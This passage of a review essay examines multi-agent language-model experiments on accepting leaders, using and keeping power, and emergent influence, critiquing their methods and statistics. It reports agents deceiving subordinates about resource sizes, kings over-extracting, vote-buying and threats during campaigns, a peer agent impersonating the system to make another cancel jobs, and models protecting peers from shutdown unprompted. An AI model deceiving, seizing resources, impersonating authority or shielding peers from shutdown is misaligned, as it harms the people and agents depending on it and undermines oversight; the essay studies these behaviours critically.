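A separate model gave the results 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. The scores in the table come from a trial with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. In a later trial with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 (14 points) and the coordinator protocol 0.767 (about 12.3 points). The gaps were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

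Agents that chose their own roles in sequence did better than agents that took roles from a coordinator, which supports part of the case for flat groups. But the researcher controlled the order in which the sequential agents chose, and the agents that went first shaped the choices left for the rest. The groups with the most freedom scored worst because their members couldn't see what the others were doing and duplicated roles.

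Weaker models also gained less from choosing their own roles. In another test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 did worse when its agents chose, scoring 0.519 compared with 0.574 for fixed roles.

Under the sequential protocol, an agent could abstain if it had little to add. In one experiment that Dochkina considers representative, 60 agents didn't contribute, and 38 of them had chosen to withdraw. (A caption in the same paper gives the voluntary share as 38%.) Under the coordinator protocol, the coordinator had excluded all 60. In groups of 256, about 45% of agents were idle.

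Abstaining changes each remaining agent's share of the decisions, but only slightly in a group this large. If 256 agents share the decisions equally, each settles 0.39% of them. If 45% drop out, the remaining 141 settle about 0.71% each. The agents that drop out lose their influence over that task, but no one gains control over what they do next. They also gave up no reward by abstaining, because taking part earned them none.

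Dochkina also reports that the groups formed shallow hierarchies, measured by the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. This depth grew from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 agents to 64, and it averaged 1.2 on the simplest tasks and 1.6 on the hardest. Dochkina describes a depth of 2 as two layers of management, but an agent can build on a peer's finished report without taking orders from that peer.

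The tasks were artificial, and no humans checked the scores. The results are therefore better evidence about how to organise such agents than about whether they would accept a leader when they had something at stake.

### Accepting a cost for a peer

Most of these agents lost little or nothing by deferring. Other experiments have tested whether a model will act for another model's benefit. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested took steps to protect a peer from being shut down, although nobody had told it to. But the models lost nothing material by doing so, as Rehm points out about research of this kind.

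Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) ran a better test in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave an agent a set of computing jobs and just enough capacity on shared machines to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and couldn't run anything unless the first paused or cancelled some of its own jobs.

Some agents gave up places in the queue. Grok 4.3 did so most often, followed by GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro further behind. The highest and lowest rates differed by 17 percentage points. A Claude agent reasoned that it shouldn't needlessly starve the other agent, but also "shouldn't just give up my own work outright."

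When an agent refused, the newcomer occasionally tried to trick it. One newcomer posed as the system, announced that the simulation was over, and ordered the other agent to cancel its jobs. The agents generally recognised that such messages came from their rival and ignored them. This is a small piece of evidence on whether a model's habit of following human instructions extends to its peers, since a peer in this experiment couldn't take control just by sounding official.

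The agents that yielded gave up some computing time but kept control over how to use the rest. However, the argument that autonomy is too useful to give up also applies to computing time, and these agents gave some away even though this hurt their own task. Agents weren't always more generous to others running on the same model. Across the seven situations Cassel and colleagues studied, Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse.

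### Other explanations

Language models learn from human writing, which contains Hobbes's argument and many stories of frightened people accepting a king. A model might submit because that is how those stories end, without considering what it would lose. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers had suggested a similar explanation for why models protect each other, which is that they could be following patterns in human data. The researchers also suggested that the models might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

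*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether models behave like people in economic games and found that they mostly don't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Only one of 12 models matched the average human offer. None matched human giving in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, but every model either cooperated far more than that or not at all.

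This counts against the idea that agents simply copy human behaviour, but people write about power differently from how they play for money in a laboratory. A model could copy human writing, such as the argument of *Leviathan*, and still make offers that no human group would make.

A better control, which none of the leadership experiments used, would disguise the story by replacing robbers and farmland with abstract moves. It would also change the payoffs in half of the runs so that submitting became the worse choice. An agent that reasons about its interests should stop submitting in those runs, while one that is repeating a story might keep submitting.

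Even if the agents gave up control because they were imitating what they had read about kings, they still gave it up, which disproves the premise that no agent cedes control. But if imitation explains the results, agents might not do the same in a situation unlike anything in their training data.

Obedience to the prompt is a more serious problem for *Artificial Leviathan*, because the instructions told agents when to concede. Guo and colleagues also observed that language-model agents tend to comply with any instruction. To separate obedience from a stable preference, researchers can keep the situation fixed and change only the wording of the prompt.

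Rehm had agents vote on a law that would permanently remove one named agent. The agents cast 5,760 votes under conditions that varied in ways such as how scarce the fish were and whether the law removed the voter or a peer. Each prompt ended with one of 12 short notes. Some described the effects of removal, while others urged the agent to think of the community or of itself. The share of agents that voted for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note.

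The notes that produced this range under extreme scarcity produced a range of less than 9 points when fish were plentiful, so the agents were responding to the situation as well as the note. But a single version of a prompt can't establish how willing a model is to sacrifice itself, and the same caution applies to every experiment here that used only one version.

Another possibility is that the agents didn't value what they gave up. Increasing the loss would test this, because an agent that cares about what it is losing should yield less often as the loss grows. Cassel and colleagues found this pattern in Claude, which was more helpful when it lost less by helping. Rehm's agents also acted as though they valued their place in the group. When agents wrote general rules for expelling members, the preview sometimes showed that a rule would expel the agent that wrote it. Qwen 3.5 122B voted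 for its own proposal 85% of the time if the preview named a peer, but only 3% of the time if it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models were less willing to expel themselves than a peer.

| Study | Changed the wording of the choice? | Changed the cost of giving way? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | No | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Not the rule on when to concede | No |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Only the instruction on honesty | No |
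| Dochkina | No | No |
| Cassel and colleagues | In a different situation, where models designed experiments on other models | Yes, for Claude |
| Rehm | Yes | Yes, through scarcity and who had to leave |

The two studies with the best controls didn't ask agents to accept a leader. An experiment that tested this could use the thresholds from the theory of submission. Each agent would have its own score and could hand its decisions to a peer, either permanently or for one round at a time. The researchers would tell each agent the chance that the peer would take everything. In the earlier ten-round example, the thresholds, meaning the highest acceptable risks, were one third for permanent submission and about five sixths for round-by-round delegation.

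An agent that decides based on its payoffs should change its answer near those points. An agent that only obeys would hand over control at any level of risk if the prompt encouraged it. An agent that treats its autonomy as something it must never give up would refuse to hand over control even to a peer that was certain to treat it well.

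## Experiments: how leaders use and keep power

An agent that accepts a leader takes a risk on how the leader will use the position. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Hierarchical Game, a public goods game that can include a manager, elections and private messages. Five agents play for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and the same payoffs as in the earlier enforcer example.

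The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gives its target 3.

In most versions, the group elects a manager every five rounds. The current manager first defends its record. All the candidates then make speeches, and they can send private offers to individual voters. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the current manager may vote for itself.

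The researchers ran the game in June 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Some groups used only one model, and others used a mix. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own total earnings.

### What managers changed

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement makes free riders cooperate. Grok agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen agents never contributed without a manager, but did so in between 56% and 76% of cases with one.

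But only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. When the researchers allowed messages but appointed no manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%. So talking may account for nearly all of Grok's improvement and most of Qwen's.

Mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six combinations reached 99% to 100% cooperation. Without one, the group that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, while the five that included Qwen fell to between 80.5% and 90%. A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains an agent that is likely to cheat. A manager may not be needed if the other agents are reliable enough, since four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time without one.

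A bad choice of manager could lower contributions. In that group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, the average contribution was 19.5 tokens. When the researchers made Qwen the permanent manager of four Claude agents, the Claude agents contributed only 10 each. Under a Grok manager, they contributed 19.9. Each of these results comes from only two games.

The managers in this last experiment apparently didn't need to use their powers. The paper lists no punishments or rewards for any of the six pairings of a manager with workers from another model. The theory of enforcement predicts this when agents believe a threat, but it would also happen if the workers were willing to contribute anyway.

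### Why managers stayed in office

In same-model groups, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections (8.3%). In those four, Grok and Claude took the post from each other, so the groups weren't gradually finding a better manager.

Seyedin and colleagues found that incumbents won without everyone's support because the votes against them were split among several challengers. In a group of five agents, for example, an incumbent can win with two votes, its own and one other, if the remaining three agents each vote for a different candidate. Those three could have replaced the incumbent by agreeing on a candidate.

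This explains how a manager can survive without a majority, but not why the extra vote kept going to the incumbent. The incumbent may be the obvious choice, like the focal points Schelling described. It also speaks first, and voters may hope for a reward from an agent that already controls the budget.

The voters may also have had little reason to want a change, because every candidate in a same-model group runs on the same model as the incumbent. In groups where the manager's job passed to a different agent each round, agents gained 299 tokens over the game, averaged across the six models, compared with 295 in groups that held elections. If it hardly matters which agent is manager, voters lose little by keeping the incumbent.

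A run-off between the two leading candidates would help separate these explanations, because the final vote couldn't split among several challengers. If incumbents still won nearly every time, vote splitting couldn't be the main reason.

It is also too early to conclude that mixing models makes leaders easier to replace. If the four changes of leader had fallen at random among all 75 elections, there would be a 16% chance that none fell in a same-model group. Elections within a game also aren't independent, because the same agents vote each time. The mixed result may come from only 12 groups. The paper's main text gives five games for each condition, but its appendix gives two to five, and six combinations playing two games each, with four votes a game, would produce exactly the 48 mixed-group elections.

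Voters change their preferences in some settings. In the fishing experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, GPT-4.1 voters strongly favoured prosocial candidates in the early cycles, and altruistic candidates gained support later. The candidates differed in personality and policy, so these voters had a clearer choice than voters in a group of five Claude agents.

### Paying the manager

Seyedin and colleagues also ran games in which the post carried a salary of 5 tokens a round, a quarter of what each agent receives at its start. They counted private deal offers, such as a promise of rewards in exchange for a vote. The table gives the average number of offers per 20-round game in same-model groups.

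| Model | Offers when the manager is unpaid | Offers when the manager earns a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Claude and Qwen were already making offers without a salary, and the salary led three more models, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, to do so. The paper is inconsistent about that number. According to its abstract, every model except GPT-4o started making deals once the job was paid, which would be five models, and a chart caption gives four.

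When holding the post cost 3 tokens a round instead, agents made fewer offers. They had been told to maximise their own earnings, so they should compete harder for a post that pays. The salary result is therefore better evidence that these agents respond to incentives than that they want power for its own sake.

Claude's and Qwen's offers for the unpaid post are harder to explain that way. However, even an unpaid manager has an advantage, because nobody else can punish it. Claude was the only model that warned other agents about punishment in private messages. It did so 13 times across all the experiments, always while campaigning. In one message, it promised a voter that free riders would "face consequences" if it became leader.

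Some messages in the count were not attempts to buy votes. The paper's example deal offers from Qwen, Gemini and GPT-4o propose matching contributions and don't mention voting. A GPT-4o-mini classifier helped sort the messages, and the researchers had not checked its categories against human judgement.

Where the researchers could trace both the vote and the reward, the two sides kept only 18% of deals. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%, and the remaining 10% are unexplained. These agents faced the commitment problem that Fearon described. A manager could hardly build a dependable following through such deals, although incumbents didn't lose their jobs over broken promises either.

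### Bosses and kings

The managers in the Hierarchical Game had to win votes and pay for the punishments they gave. Borah (2026) removed both limits in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. His simulation, SovSim, adapts an experiment that the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with human players.

Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool that starts at $120. Each round they take money from it in multiples of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can therefore take $60 a round from a full pool, or $15 each, and it will refill. The game lasts up to 12 rounds.

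Borah compared four versions:

- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took, then takes up to $30.
- **King:** three peasants choose first, each taking up to $30. The king then takes as much of the remainder as it likes.
- **King who may misreport:** the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false. The peasants know this.

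Among equals, ten of the eleven models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The exception, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs.

The next table shows how often the agent in charge took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount. Borah published counts of false announcements for six of the models.

| Model | Boss took too much | King took too much | Misreporting king took too much | False announcements | Average rounds survived under a king |
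|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 63% | 82% | 100% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| o3 | 25% | 56% | 34% | 91% | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | 50% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 39% | 77% | – | 11.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 50% | 100% | – | 2.0 |
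| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 100% | 100% | – | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 85% | 8% | 100% | – | 12.0 |

Taking more than an equal share didn't always destroy the pool. The GPT-5 boss took about $30 in every round, while its three workers took about $9 each. Because the workers held back, the total of $57 a round stayed just under the sustainable limit. The pool lasted all 12 rounds, and the boss got more than half of the money taken.

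Kings that emptied the pool early usually hurt themselves too. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king that takes everything gets 84 ÷ 3 = $28, and the game ends. If it takes $24 instead, it gets 24 ÷ 3 + 60 ÷ 4 = $23, and the remaining $60 doubles to $120. If it did this for 11 rounds and emptied the pool in the 12th, it would earn $281, about ten times as much.

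These results are evidence of poor planning as well as greed. In a separate quiz, all six models that Borah tested chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time, yet several ruined the pool within a round or two when they played as king. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because agents received a formula for their payoff "this month" and had to say how much they would take this month.

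The king played by GPT-4o came closer to acting in its own long-term interest. It took about $15 a round until round 11, then about $75 in the last round. Its stated reason was that it no longer had to consider whether the pool would recover. It held back only while restraint benefited it, which is how Carlsmith expects an agent to behave when the consequences of grabbing power are what deter it.

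### False announcements

Across the six models, kings gave a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the models usually understated it, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini overstated it. The average error ranged from $17 for GPT-4o to $120 for o4-mini.

The instructions made lying an obvious option by telling the king that its figure didn't have to match the true one and asking it to explain its "strategy for this announcement". The experiment therefore shows that these models will mislead their subordinates when the rules openly permit it, but not that they would do so unprompted.

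Giving the king this extra power didn't significantly shorten the pool's life across the six models, because the pool had already collapsed quickly under most kings. But it raised the king's share of what the peasants left by about nine percentage points and made payoffs less equal. The change was much larger for Gemini 3.1 Flash. As an ordinary king, it rarely took too much, and its pool survived every run. When it could misreport, it took too much in every round, and its pool lasted three rounds.

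Human stories about kings don't seem to explain the results. Borah repeated the ordinary king version with neutral names such as "Agent D" in place of "king" and "peasant". GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of what was left and ruined the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still kept its pool going in all five runs. He tested only these two models, but the experiments on submission had no check of this kind.

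His comparison with people is less reliable. Human kings took $18.16 on average in the original experiment, close to GPT-4o's $17.40 in its first round and far below GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. But the people played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. The paper also reports that human peasants left an average of $13.41 in the pool, which is impossible because the rules always leave at least $30 there.

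### What might topple a leader

The subordinates in Borah's study could not remove a king, and voters in the Hierarchical Game rarely used their power to remove a leader. *Emergent Leadership and Frame Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (Claude Opus 4.6)* claims to identify what makes leaders lose power. It is a self-published summary of more than 1,000 simulated social games in which all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

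According to the summary, leaders lost their position 95% of the time after contradicting themselves, but only 10% of the time after getting a fact wrong. Influence also protected those who already had it. When a leader lost its position, a successor could keep its way of framing the group's situation. Groups with a three-part system of government were the most stable, at 87.5%.

The summary doesn't include the rules of the games, a definition of losing leadership, or the number of games behind each percentage. The 87.5% result could come from as few as eight games. These figures are best treated as hypotheses to test.

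The difference between contradictions and factual errors is plausible, because agents can spot a contradiction by rereading the conversation but may need outside knowledge to notice a factual error. If the difference is real, leaders would have a reason to stick to a bad plan, since changing course could hurt them more than being wrong.

### What limited abuse

In SovSim, capping what the leader could take made the pool last much longer, even though it didn't make the leader less selfish. Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss, whose take was capped, and 4.5 under a king, whose take was not. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss in 22, equally long in 7, and less long in 1. The gain was largest for GPT-5, from 3.8 rounds to the full 12.

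Elections helped in the fishing experiment by Faulkner and colleagues. A competitive GPT-4o agent took about 35 tons of fish per cycle as permanent leader, and about 11 when it had to run for election against altruistic, prosocial and individualistic candidates. Part of that gap arises because groups under a permanent competitive leader usually collapsed after one cycle, so its average mostly reflects catches from a full lake. Only the leader saw everyone's true catch, and it could lie about the figures in its report to the group. Rival candidates could expose the lie in a later cycle, once they could see the earlier figures.

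Making punishments public seemed to reduce lying in the Hierarchical Game. Seyedin and colleagues counted a lie when an agent contributed much less or more than it had said it would. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never lied when punishments were public, but lied in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases, respectively, when the manager punished anonymously. Qwen lied about 21% of the time under either rule.

These are small changes from a handful of games, and the paper doesn't estimate how much its results vary by chance. The variation can be large. Two of the paper's experiments tested same-model groups with no manager and no messages, and Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. The measure also covers what agents said about their own contributions, so it doesn't show whether public scrutiny made managers punish more fairly.

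Requiring a majority usually stopped leaders from expelling other agents, but this may not have been good for the group. In the harshest version of his fishery, Rehm let one agent pass laws alone. Every proposed law that expelled a member then took effect, compared with 3.4% when the group voted. Under this dictator, 15% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 2.5% under majority vote, but the difference could be due to chance, and agents the dictator had expelled didn't count as starved. The average number of agents left at the end was almost the same, at 0.47 under the dictator and 0.45 under majority vote.

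Spreading authority among several agents is another possible safeguard. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three sets of rules labelled communist, socialist and federal. These were simplified scenarios that differed in how they concentrated and supervised power, so they aren't evidence about real countries. The table shows the share of runs in which a separate language model, reading the transcripts, found at least one direct abuse of authority or corrupt exchange.

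| Model | Communist rules | Socialist rules | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru credit the lower rates under the socialist rules to distributed authority and collective oversight. They conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail under almost every structure. That exception is important because, under the same socialist rules, Claude had no such failures and the small Qwen model failed every time. GPT-5 mini and Claude also each did worst under a different set of rules. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 8 to 12 runs in each case. The researchers also found that light safeguards did not reliably prevent severe abuse.

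### Winning an office and taking it by force

A manager that wins every election has kept power without seizing it, because the other agents were free to vote for someone else.

None of these experiments let an agent choose between running for an office and taking it by force. In the Hierarchical Game, the elected post could change hands only through a vote. Borah assigned the role of king for the whole game. The program running Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's simulation stopped any agent from forcing another to act. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society with a "Power-Preservation Index" to measure self-serving behaviour, but Rehm points out that the society's elections have no binding effect.

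The robbers in *Artificial Leviathan* gained subordinates by force, but they weren't competing for an existing office, and no subordinate could overthrow its superior.

Rehm's fishery came closer to allowing a takeover, since any three of the five agents could vote to expel the other two. The coalition model of Acemoglu and his co-authors predicts that three of five equally strong agents will do this, because three is a stable size. Rehm's agents almost never did. However, they had a different goal from the agents in the model, and having fewer rivals gave them no extra political power.

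In SovSim, the models acting as kings took far more than their share of a common pool, but the researcher had given them the right to do so. Their behaviour suggests that some models will exploit authority they already have. It doesn't show whether they would take risks to get authority or fight to keep it. The Hierarchical Game couldn't test whether models would fight to keep authority either, because a manager that lost an election had no way to refuse to leave.

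## Simulated societies: influence that concentrates without being granted or taken

The Hierarchical Game and SovSim included the post of manager or king from the start. Other simulations had no such post, and influence still became unequal. These studies define "influence" differently. In one, an agent has influence if other agents' choices match its suggestions, and in another, if it produces more than its share of the group's work. In a colony of 50 agents in the video game Minecraft, one agent became a leader whose orders the others followed.

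### Whose proposals the others adopt

The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described rural society as circles of obligation that weaken with distance from the family. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would form a similar society. The simulation ran 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. Each agent needed its own mix of three kinds of goods.

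Each round had four steps:

1. The software sorted the agents into communities, in which agents that trusted each other were more likely to end up together.
2. The members made speeches and proposed how to divide up the work. An agent could propose a plan for itself and for up to three others.
3. Each agent chose how to spend its own time. It didn't have to follow anyone's proposal.
4. The community pooled its goods and shared them out according to what each member wanted. The agents then updated their trust in one another.

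Ji and colleagues measured an agent's "decision authority" by how closely other agents' final choices matched what it had proposed for them. Suppose agent A proposes that B spend 50% of its time on the first good, 30% on the second and 20% on the third, and B chooses 50%, 40% and 10%. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If B had spent all its time on the third good, the mismatch would have been 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.98. According to the paper, authority approaches 1 when proposals match choices closely and 0 when they don't.

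The formula printed in the paper doesn't behave this way:

authority = 1 ÷ (*w* × total mismatch), where *w* = 1 + 1 ÷ number of proposals to others

For the closer match above, the formula gives 1 ÷ (2 × 0.02) = 25. An agent that made ten such proposals would score about 4.5, lower than an agent that made only one. But the study found that agents with more proposals had more authority, so the researchers' code presumably uses a different formula.

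That finding held whether all the agents had the same skills or each group was best at producing one good. Agents that made proposals to more agents had more authority. Elaborate speeches, past earnings and trust in the community had no reliable independent effect. Authority stayed unequal throughout the 30 rounds, especially when the agents had different skills. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority came from setting the agenda.

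But part of this result is built into the measure, because an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero. A close match also doesn't prove influence. The agents soon settled into stable kinds of work, so an agent could score highly by proposing that its neighbours keep doing the same work. To measure influence, the researchers could rerun a round without A's proposal and see whether B chose differently.

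The main statistical analysis uses 540 observations, which is 18 agents times 30 rounds. The researchers ran each version five times, so the analysis seems to use either one run or averages across all five.

When skills were equal, only 6.9% of proposals crossed between the two families, although cross-family pairs make up about 24% of all possible pairs. However, the software had already grouped the agents by trust, so many of them may have had no one from the other family to make a proposal to.

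It is also unclear whether family ties brought authority. In one analysis, family members with a strong sense of belonging had much more authority when skills were equal. Another table for the same model and the same skills shows almost no effect.

The agents' instructions encouraged them to think about status. After every round, each agent had to rate the others' actions for qualities such as strength, respect shown and attempts to command. When the researchers removed the parts of the program that handled emotion, moral judgement and trust, average authority fell by 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (The paper's scores for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are identical, so one set may be a copying mistake.) The study is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when nobody has prompted them to compare their standing.

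### A busy minority

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) avoids that problem by using ordinary work tasks. Groups of 8 to 512 agents wrote code, made plans, solved reasoning problems and answered questions. All the agents in a run had the same model, prompt and tools, but the researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other. In a chain, for example, each agent was linked only to its neighbours, while in a star every message went through a central agent.

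They divided the work into claims, the intermediate results that agents produced. An agent could delegate part of a task, revise or contradict an earlier claim, or merge several claims into one. All the steps that trace back to one original claim form a cascade.

| What Venkatesh and Cui counted | Largest value | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that followed from one delegated task | 118 | 2.28 |
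| Revisions in a row | 74 | 2.41 |
| Agents contradicting the same claim | 83 | 2.16 |
| Claims combined in one merge | 33 | 2.71 |
| All steps in one cascade | 1,320 | 2.22 |

Most cascades stayed small, but a few became enormous. Venkatesh and Cui describe the sizes with a truncated power law:

P(size = *x*) ∝ *x*^(−α) × e^(−*x* ÷ *c*)

A smaller α means very large cascades are more common. The cut-off *c* reflects limits such as how much text an agent can read. With α = 2.22, cascades above a given size are only about 2.3 times as common as cascades above twice that size, until the cut-off starts to matter.

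To test this claim, the researchers estimated α by maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the value under which the data would be most probable and is more careful than drawing a straight line through a chart. For whole cascades, the truncated power law fitted better than a pure power law (*p* = 0.012) and better than a log-normal curve (*p* = 0.001), which can look very similar.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks. A pure power law is a truncated power law with its cut-off at infinity, so the truncated version can never fit worse. The test the paper describes is meant for curves where neither is a special case of the other. These tests also treat cascades as independent, but cascades from the same run share agents and tasks.

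The exponents need an independent check. The paper says that α stays between 2 and 3 across tasks and communication patterns, but its own table has values from 1.82 to 3.07. The values also vary less than separate estimates from noisy data normally would. Switching from a chain to a mesh, in which agents have many links, lowers α by exactly 0.30 in all 16 comparisons. Switching from coding to planning lowers it by exactly 0.22 in all 16.

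The power law describes the sizes of cascades, and the evidence about inequality among agents is separate. In large groups, the most active tenth of participating agents did up to about 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. The inequality increased with group size.

Venkatesh and Cui explain this by preferential attachment, in which whatever already has attention attracts more of it. In their model, the chance that an agent builds on claim *i* depends on *x*ᵢ, the number of steps that already refer to it:

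P(claim *i*) = *x*ᵢ^β ÷ the sum of *x*ⱼ^β over all claims *j*

Suppose one claim has 8 steps and another has 2. If β is 0, an agent is equally likely to pick either. If β is 1, it picks the 8-step claim 80% of the time, and if β is 2, about 94% of the time. An agent whose claim gets attention early can therefore keep attracting work even if the claim is no better than the others. Across the conditions tested, higher estimates of β went with a larger share of the work for the top tenth (correlation 0.97).

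Some inequality would appear even without this mechanism. If 100 claims went to 100 agents at random, the ten busiest agents would typically produce about 30 of them. Counting only the agents that took part reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The communication pattern also matters, because a star network puts one agent at the centre by design.

A larger problem is that this "elite" needn't have any power. The measure counts how many claims an agent produces, and a claim also gains attention when other agents contradict it. An agent could join the elite by making a mistake that dozens of others try to correct, or by doing work that others hand to it. The study doesn't show how much power any agent had in the sense used to measure concentration, which is the top agent's share of *decisions*.

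It does suggest that a simple rule can spread the work more evenly. The researchers added a rule that made agents merge existing claims whenever new branches got too far ahead of merges. The most active agents' share of the work fell, and groups completed more tasks. The improvement ranged from 2% for question answering in a chain to 12% for planning in a mesh.

### Following the majority

Agents can also end up acting alike without focusing on any particular agent. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and picked again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for it. According to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), most of the ten models tested tended to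 choose the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

The researchers found that all the models followed the same mathematical rule and differed in only one number, the "majority force", which measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. Physicists use the same rule for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. In its standard form, it is:

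P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × force × lead))

Here the lead is the share of agents that chose A minus the share that chose B. If 60% chose A and 40% chose B, the lead is 0.2. With a force of 0.5, the next agent chooses A 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. With a force of 2, it chooses A 69% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. The change from shrinking to growing happens at a force of 1.

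Each model also has a group size above which agreement becomes extremely unlikely and the group stays split. Öz gives this size for four of the models.

| Model | Approximate largest group that still agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | 80 agents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 agents, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than the 1,000 agents tested, or exactly that many |

More capable models generally kept larger groups together. All four models are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones. De Marzo cautions that the study found a basic ingredient of coordination and didn't test whether agents can work together on complex tasks.

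Going along with a majority is different from obeying a leader, because a leader that everyone obeys could take the group with it when it changes plans. Suppose 55 of 100 agents use agent 7's plan and 45 use agent 12's. If the majority force is strong, all 100 may end up with agent 7's plan. By the simple measure of concentration, agent 7's share would seem to rise from 55% to 100%. But if agent 7 then switched to another plan, the other 99 would keep the old one, and agent 7 would probably switch back to it.

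Conformity can still help create a leader if something repeatedly gives the same agent an early lead. Nothing could do so in De Marzo's experiment, because the options were meaningless and the agents saw only which ones had been chosen. In a working group, one agent might always post its plan first, or the others might remember that its last plan worked. A few agents would then adopt its plan for a good reason, and the rest would adopt it because many others had. Most of the group could end up following the same agent on every task without judging whether it deserved to be followed.

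Preferential attachment works similarly, but it spreads attention rather than agreement. A claim can attract a lot of work because agents disagree about it. A group with both tendencies might argue at length about the first proposal and then unite behind it, which would give the agent that made it an advantage at both stages.

### The first name in the directory

Something like this happened in Civ50, a 2026 experiment by Y Combinator Labs, the start-up investor's research lab, and Olam Labs, a start-up that builds environments for testing groups of agents. They put 50 agents into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They could message one another, write shared files and look each other up in a directory.

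Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* describes a simulated society of 50 AI agents. The group never held a vote, but 46 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, the agent listed first in the directory. If the other 49 had each picked a name at random, Ada would have received about one of these first messages on average. By the end, Ada had received 616 of the roughly 5,900 messages the agents sent, about five times an equal share.

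Ada used this position to write a plan for the settlement and began to decide what to build, where to store things and who should do which job. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* adds that other agents asked Ada for permission before they acted. After the third night, Ada told everyone to stop digging and exploring far away and to wait in lit, closed shelters until it had safe work for them. Many did, and food ran short because they were no longer gathering it.

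Ada was a leader in the full sense, because the others changed what they were doing when Ada told them to. They ceded control without being forced, since Ada could not punish anyone. But they were delegating rather than submitting, because they could have stopped listening at any time.

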